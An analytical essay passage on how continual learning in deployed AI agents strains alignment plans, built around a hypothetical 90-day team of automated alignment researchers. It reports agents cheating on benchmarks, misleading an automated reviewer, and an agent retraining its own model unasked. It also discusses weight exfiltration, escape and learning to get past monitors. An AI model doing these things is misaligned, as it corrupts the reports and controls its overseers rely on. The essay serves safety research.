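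Interactions between changes are also much harder to assess in an agent with memory. A device with three planned changes has eight possible versions (2³), and a manufacturer can test them all. An agent that may or may not have each of 30 notes in its memory has more than a billion possible memories (2³⁰). Most of those differences will be harmless, but a developer could test only a sample of them.

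These problems are smaller for agents with narrower jobs. An agent that only handles refunds for one shop has a clear purpose and a limited set of actions, and the shop can check its decisions against a written policy. A change control plan could work almost as well for this agent as for a medical device. Regulators could therefore accept such plans for narrow agents first and require a new assessment whenever the developer adds a new kind of work. That would follow the EU's rule on changes to a system's intended purpose, but it would not help much with general-purpose agents.

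Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies another provider's high-risk system takes on the duties of a provider. The coding agent in Irregular's experiment retrained and replaced its own model without being told to. If that happened in a high-risk system, the company that gave the agent access to the weights would be the obvious candidate for those duties, but the Act does not specifically address a modification that no person chose to make.

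## Do the three pillars still describe the problem?

OpenAI's 2023 plan applies its three pillars to a model that developers finish training before they rely on it. If the system keeps learning after that, there are three plausible views of the plan:

- **The pillars stand.** Learning in use is more training, so each update needs oversight, a view of how it generalizes, and validation.
- **The plan needs a fourth pillar.** The existing three describe how to produce a trustworthy model. Keeping it trustworthy also takes monitoring, limits on change, and rollback.
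- **The plan is about the wrong object.** Developers should align the update rule and the whole deployed system, of which a snapshot is only one state.

The plan's first goal, an automated alignment researcher, is a good test of these views. Suppose a company starts 50 copies of a validated model and has them work for 90 days on making the model's successor more honest. The copies share one memory. Every night, the company trains them on the day's work, rewarding methods that raise safety scores and reports that the alignment team approves. No one reviews individual notes or nightly updates.

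### What automated alignment researchers do now

Anthropic has run much shorter versions of this, each lasting up to 48 hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one alignment failure at a time, such as deception. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. Every attempt started in a new session, but the agent kept a memory file, and the team shared a forum and a leaderboard.

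For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Each method's score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap it closed on each benchmark, so a method that closed 80% of one gap and 20% of another scored √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%. A method that failed to improve results on one of the benchmarks scored zero. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the ten failures and improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They beat the ideas of experienced human researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

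In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The comparison somewhat overstates Sonnet 5's performance, because Sonnet 5 chose its method using the same kind of audit that produced the final scores.

Shared memory seems to help. In a test on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the agents could no longer read each other's findings, though each figure comes from a single run.

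The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In other attempts, agents imitated the benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. A team made about 160 attempts per failure. At that pace, it would make about 7,200 attempts in 90 days and cheat in about 170 of them, even if the rate didn't rise.

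Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal it in their reasoning, but it warns that this may not hold for future models. People also kept control of the task by choosing the failures, the benchmarks and the rules. The agents' own weights did not change.

### The case that the pillars stand

On day 40, the 90-day researcher is a model that has trained on everything up to day 39 and is about to do another day's work. Developers face the same situation when ordinary training ends, and in both cases they have to ask whether the training signal was good, how its lessons will generalize and whether the result is safe. They have to ask more often when the model keeps learning in use. Chan suggests that solving continual learning "in the right ways" could avoid the safety issues it raises, since keeping a system aligned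 is closely related to keeping it from forgetting.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives this view its most detailed support. It outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its company's work. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which one AI system makes a case and another looks for flaws, so that people can judge answers they could not check alone. This training continues during deployment, with a debate about whether each action was right and retraining at regular intervals. Because the agent keeps learning from new cases as the work changes, its error rate should stay below a fixed limit.

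The argument requires a "low-stakes" setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the delay before retraining, and *T* the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the agent's total loss compared with an aligned system could be kept within

constant × ρ*k*√*T*

If the agent makes four times as many decisions, this limit only doubles, so the average loss per decision falls. But the limit is useless if ρ is very large. An agent trying to copy its weights outside the company needs to succeed only once. Steven Byrnes makes this objection to learning from experience in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, where he writes that for some plans, such as escaping or editing the reward, "an after-the-fact update is already too late".

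Buhl and colleagues keep the stakes low by placing the agent in an offline datacenter, letting it work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and then resetting the datacenter. They also make the worst-case assumption that all of its remaining errors serve a hidden plan. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions per period and at most 0.1% of them are bad. That allows up to ten bad actions before each reset, which is well below the threshold if serious harm takes at least 100 coordinated bad actions. The 90-day researcher works through 180 such periods without a reset, so up to 1,800 bad actions could build on one another.

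Retraining does not solve this, because the retrained model would still use the old notes. The best argument that the pillars still apply therefore depends on removing the long shared memory that makes the 90-day case difficult. Buhl and colleagues also say that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. One reason is that developers don't know how to ensure an agent isn't avoiding good strategies in training to keep them from being reinforced.

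### The case for a fourth pillar

Alex Mallen's essay for Redwood Research states that plans to make a model aligned at the end of training won't necessarily catch misalignment that arises well into deployment. This is the main reason to add something to the plan. In the 90-day example, every copy could be honest on day 1, and a few notes written in the second month could still lead the group to pursue a different aim.

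Mallen still sees uses for the pillars. Oversight methods can improve supervision throughout deployment as well as training, and may help people notice a bad value as it spreads. Before release, developers could use the same methods to ask the AI which situations would lead its copies to spread such values. These methods might fail if some copies deliberately worked against them. Mallen also points to AI control, a set of methods designed to keep a system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. If those methods worked against a model that was hostile from the start, they would also work against one that became hostile later.

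Today, developers can remove dangerous material early in training and correct bad habits near the end, which gives safety work what *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the "last-mover advantage". Safety work loses this advantage when an agent learns on the job, because that learning happens after safety training. The agent may also find material that developers had removed from its original training data, including information about the safeguards that monitor it.

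A fourth pillar would set limits on what the job can change. Bach and colleagues express such a limit using VISAGE, the measure of how wide a model's safety basin is:

VISAGE(θ₀) − VISAGE(θₜ) ≤ δ for every *t*

Here θ₀ is the original model, θₜ the model after step *t*, and δ the largest acceptable loss of safety. Because the condition applies at every step, a researcher that was unsafe on day 40 would violate it even if it had recovered by day 90. Bach and colleagues considered the condition impractical to enforce directly, so they chose safer training examples instead. VISAGE measures only refusals, so it would probably miss a researcher that had begun to exaggerate its results.

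*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a framework for models that keep learning, describes a softer limit, in which training rewards what people currently prefer and penalizes movement away from earlier, aligned versions. According to the paper, what people want from a model also changes as rules and norms do. Holding the researcher too closely to how it behaved on its first day could preserve mistakes that the company has since discovered, so someone must decide which old behavior to keep.

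### The case for aligning the update rule

Behdin and colleagues give a formal way to describe an agent that never stops learning. A learning rule σ takes the agent's history *h* and gives a probability for each policy (way of choosing actions) that the agent might have next. Behdin and colleagues use the idea to argue for better performance, but it also separates two kinds of validation:

- Validating a snapshot means checking that the current policy π₀ is safe.
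- Validating an update rule means checking that the policies produced by σ(*h*) are safe for every history *h* that the agent is likely to have.

A snapshot test can miss problems that arise when an agent reuses what it has learned. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues argue that people need to check safety both when the system accepts an update and when it later uses the result. An update that helps with one task isn't automatically authorized for wider use.

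For example, on day 10 one of the 50 copies notes that safety scores are noisy and that running the same method again can give a better result. On day 25 another copy summarizes the note as "run each method several times". By day 40 every copy does this as standard procedure and reports its best score. If the random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points too high on average. A tester who read the memory on day 10 would have found only an accurate and useful remark about noise.

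The August agents took a similar step. One of them justified resubmitting an unchanged method by writing that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

However, developers can't validate an update rule without the model it starts from. In the hair-trigger proof, two models give the same answers and go through the same update, but only one becomes unsafe. Developers would have to validate the starting system and the rule together, over a range of histories. Covering those histories is the hard part, because nobody can list everything that 50 researchers might write to one another in 90 days.

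"The whole deployed system" is also a broad target. A training team can try to make a model more honest, but it's much less clear how to train a combination of weights, notes, tools and colleagues, so the update-rule view is more useful for deciding what to test than how to train.

### What developers would have to show

| Pillar | For a fixed model | Also for the 90-day researcher |
|---|---|---|
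| Scalable oversight | The training signal rewarded good work | The signal still rewards good work on day 90 |
| Generalization | Good behavior carries over from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones | What the agents learn each day doesn't damage their behavior elsewhere |
| Validation | The finished model behaves well in tests | The complete system stays safe between tests, and people can stop a bad change in time |

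The August results leave a gap under generalization because Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether their safety gains persist when a model goes through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The 90-day researcher goes through more training every night, and its successor may do the same. In the same experiment, methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalize well. The company risks the same result if it rewards its agents using one fixed safety score for three months.

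Validation becomes much slower. The August agents could try many methods because each training run took half an hour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that harder failures may appear only in work that lasts for days. If each of 160 methods needed a 90-day trial and a company ran five at a time, the search would take almost eight years. Developers will therefore need shorter tests that predict what happens in long deployments.

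One candidate from Chan's talk is metamorphic testing, which checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes and doesn't require knowing the right answer. Testers could show the 90-day researcher the same results twice, first as evidence for its own method and then as evidence for another team's. If it judged its own method more favorably, that would show it had become biased. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied such tests to continual learning and they are unlikely to be enough.

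### Who supplies the training signal?

When results serve as the reward, whoever decides how to measure them determines the signal. In the earlier Anthropic experiment on weak-to-strong training, agents found ways to score well without solving the intended problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that on a set of math problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from finding ideas to designing evaluations.

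When approval is the reward, it comes from the alignment team that reads the reports. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this is dangerous for tasks that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. Deciding what an honesty test implies about a much more capable model is one such task.

Training on approval also makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose 100 reports each contain an error, half of them obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They approve five reports with obvious errors and 45 with subtle ones. The nightly training then rewards all 50, so the agents mostly learn to make the kind of errors reviewers miss.

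Combining measured results with human approval may not correct the flaws in either. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, propose combining them in a chapter that Byrnes quotes. The agent would learn from measurable outcomes, such as a student's exam results, while user feedback adjusted which outcomes counted. Byrnes objects that the measurements can still diverge from what people want. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. In the 90-day example, a method that exploits a weakness in the benchmark would raise the score, and a persuasive report about the method would win approval.

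Extra reviews help less if they share a weakness. If five independent checks each missed a false claim 20% of the time, all five would miss it 0.03% of the time. If they tended to miss the same claims, the figure could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated research to contain many shared errors, because the agents have the same weights and training. Shared memory would probably add to the problem. Even in the August runs, 98% of the proposed methods for reducing sycophancy relied on one published technique.

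Bowkis and colleagues still regard generalization and scalable oversight as the leading ways to train agents for such tasks. They also assume that each agent's capabilities stay fixed from its release until its successor replaces it. A misleading signal is therefore a problem even if agents don't learn after release, which supports the view that the pillars still matter. The problem is more urgent if agents do keep learning, because a weakness in the signal can affect them again every night.

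Developers could let the overseer learn too, so that it keeps up with the agents, but they would then have a second changing system to validate. They also have to keep the agents from learning how the monitor scores their work. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, letting the agents learn this would amount to training them to get past the monitor. It might be safer to update the agents only on work the monitor has accepted, without showing them its scores.

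### Who is responsible for an update nobody approved?

The survey by Chen and colleagues separates estimating how useful a possible update is from deciding whether the system may adopt it. Anthropic's August experiment made a similar distinction for training methods. The leaderboard ranked them by score, but a monitor had to approve the code before an agent could run it, and had to approve it again if the agent changed it.

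No person approved each method, but people had written the rules the monitor applied. If a method followed those rules and was still bad, responsibility would therefore fall mainly on the people who wrote them and on whoever decided the monitor was reliable enough. Chen and colleagues point out that passing such a check shows only that an update meets the conditions someone thought to include.

The 90-day researcher has no such gate for its notes or nightly updates. If it drifts, the training team could say it only designed the reward, while the alignment team could say it only approved reports. The three views assign responsibility differently. If the three pillars are kept, the training team remains responsible for every version its process creates. A fourth pillar would give an operations team the duty to watch the system and the authority to stop it. Under the update-rule view, whoever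 approves the starting model and the rule is responsible for every change the rule permits, much as a medical device company is responsible for updates under an approved change plan.

Any of these assignments could work if the company made it before day 1. An operations team would also need the power to stop the work without the consent of the people waiting for its results.

### Which disagreements are only about labels?

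The choice between keeping three pillars and adding a fourth is largely about labels. Buhl and colleagues don't propose a fourth pillar, but their sketch includes monitoring, isolation and regular resets. A company could list these same measures under validation or under a new heading.

Treating the problem as a separate pillar could still give it its own staff and budget. Mallen wrote in 2025 that dozens or hundreds of researchers were studying deceptive goals that arise in training, while goals that spread through memory were "highly under-investigated". Mallen also knew of no leading company that had addressed this risk in its safety policies or research.

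The views differ substantively on what to do when something goes wrong. Suppose that on day 40 the alignment team finds that its researchers have started exaggerating their results.

- If learning in use is just more training, the natural response is to reward accurate reports and keep going. This preserves what the agents have learned, but moves them further from the tested model.
- Under a fourth pillar, the company would restore the weights and memory from day 30. That removes recent changes at the cost of ten days' learning.
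- On the update-rule view, the company must also find out why the exaggeration paid off. If the team had been approving exaggerated reports, the restored agents would probably learn the same habit again.

More training works only if the team can now recognize an exaggerated report. If it can't, rollback is safer, but the company still needs a better signal before it restarts the agents. Anthropic used both responses when it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview and changed the tasks that had encouraged the model's bad behavior.

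The views also differ on whether good results for a series of snapshots can show the system is safe. The note about noisy scores suggests that they can't, unless each test also covers how the agents might later use what is in their memory. For the 90-day researcher, the company would need to approve the starting model, the reward and the rules for shared memory as one package, and review the package again whenever it changed any part.
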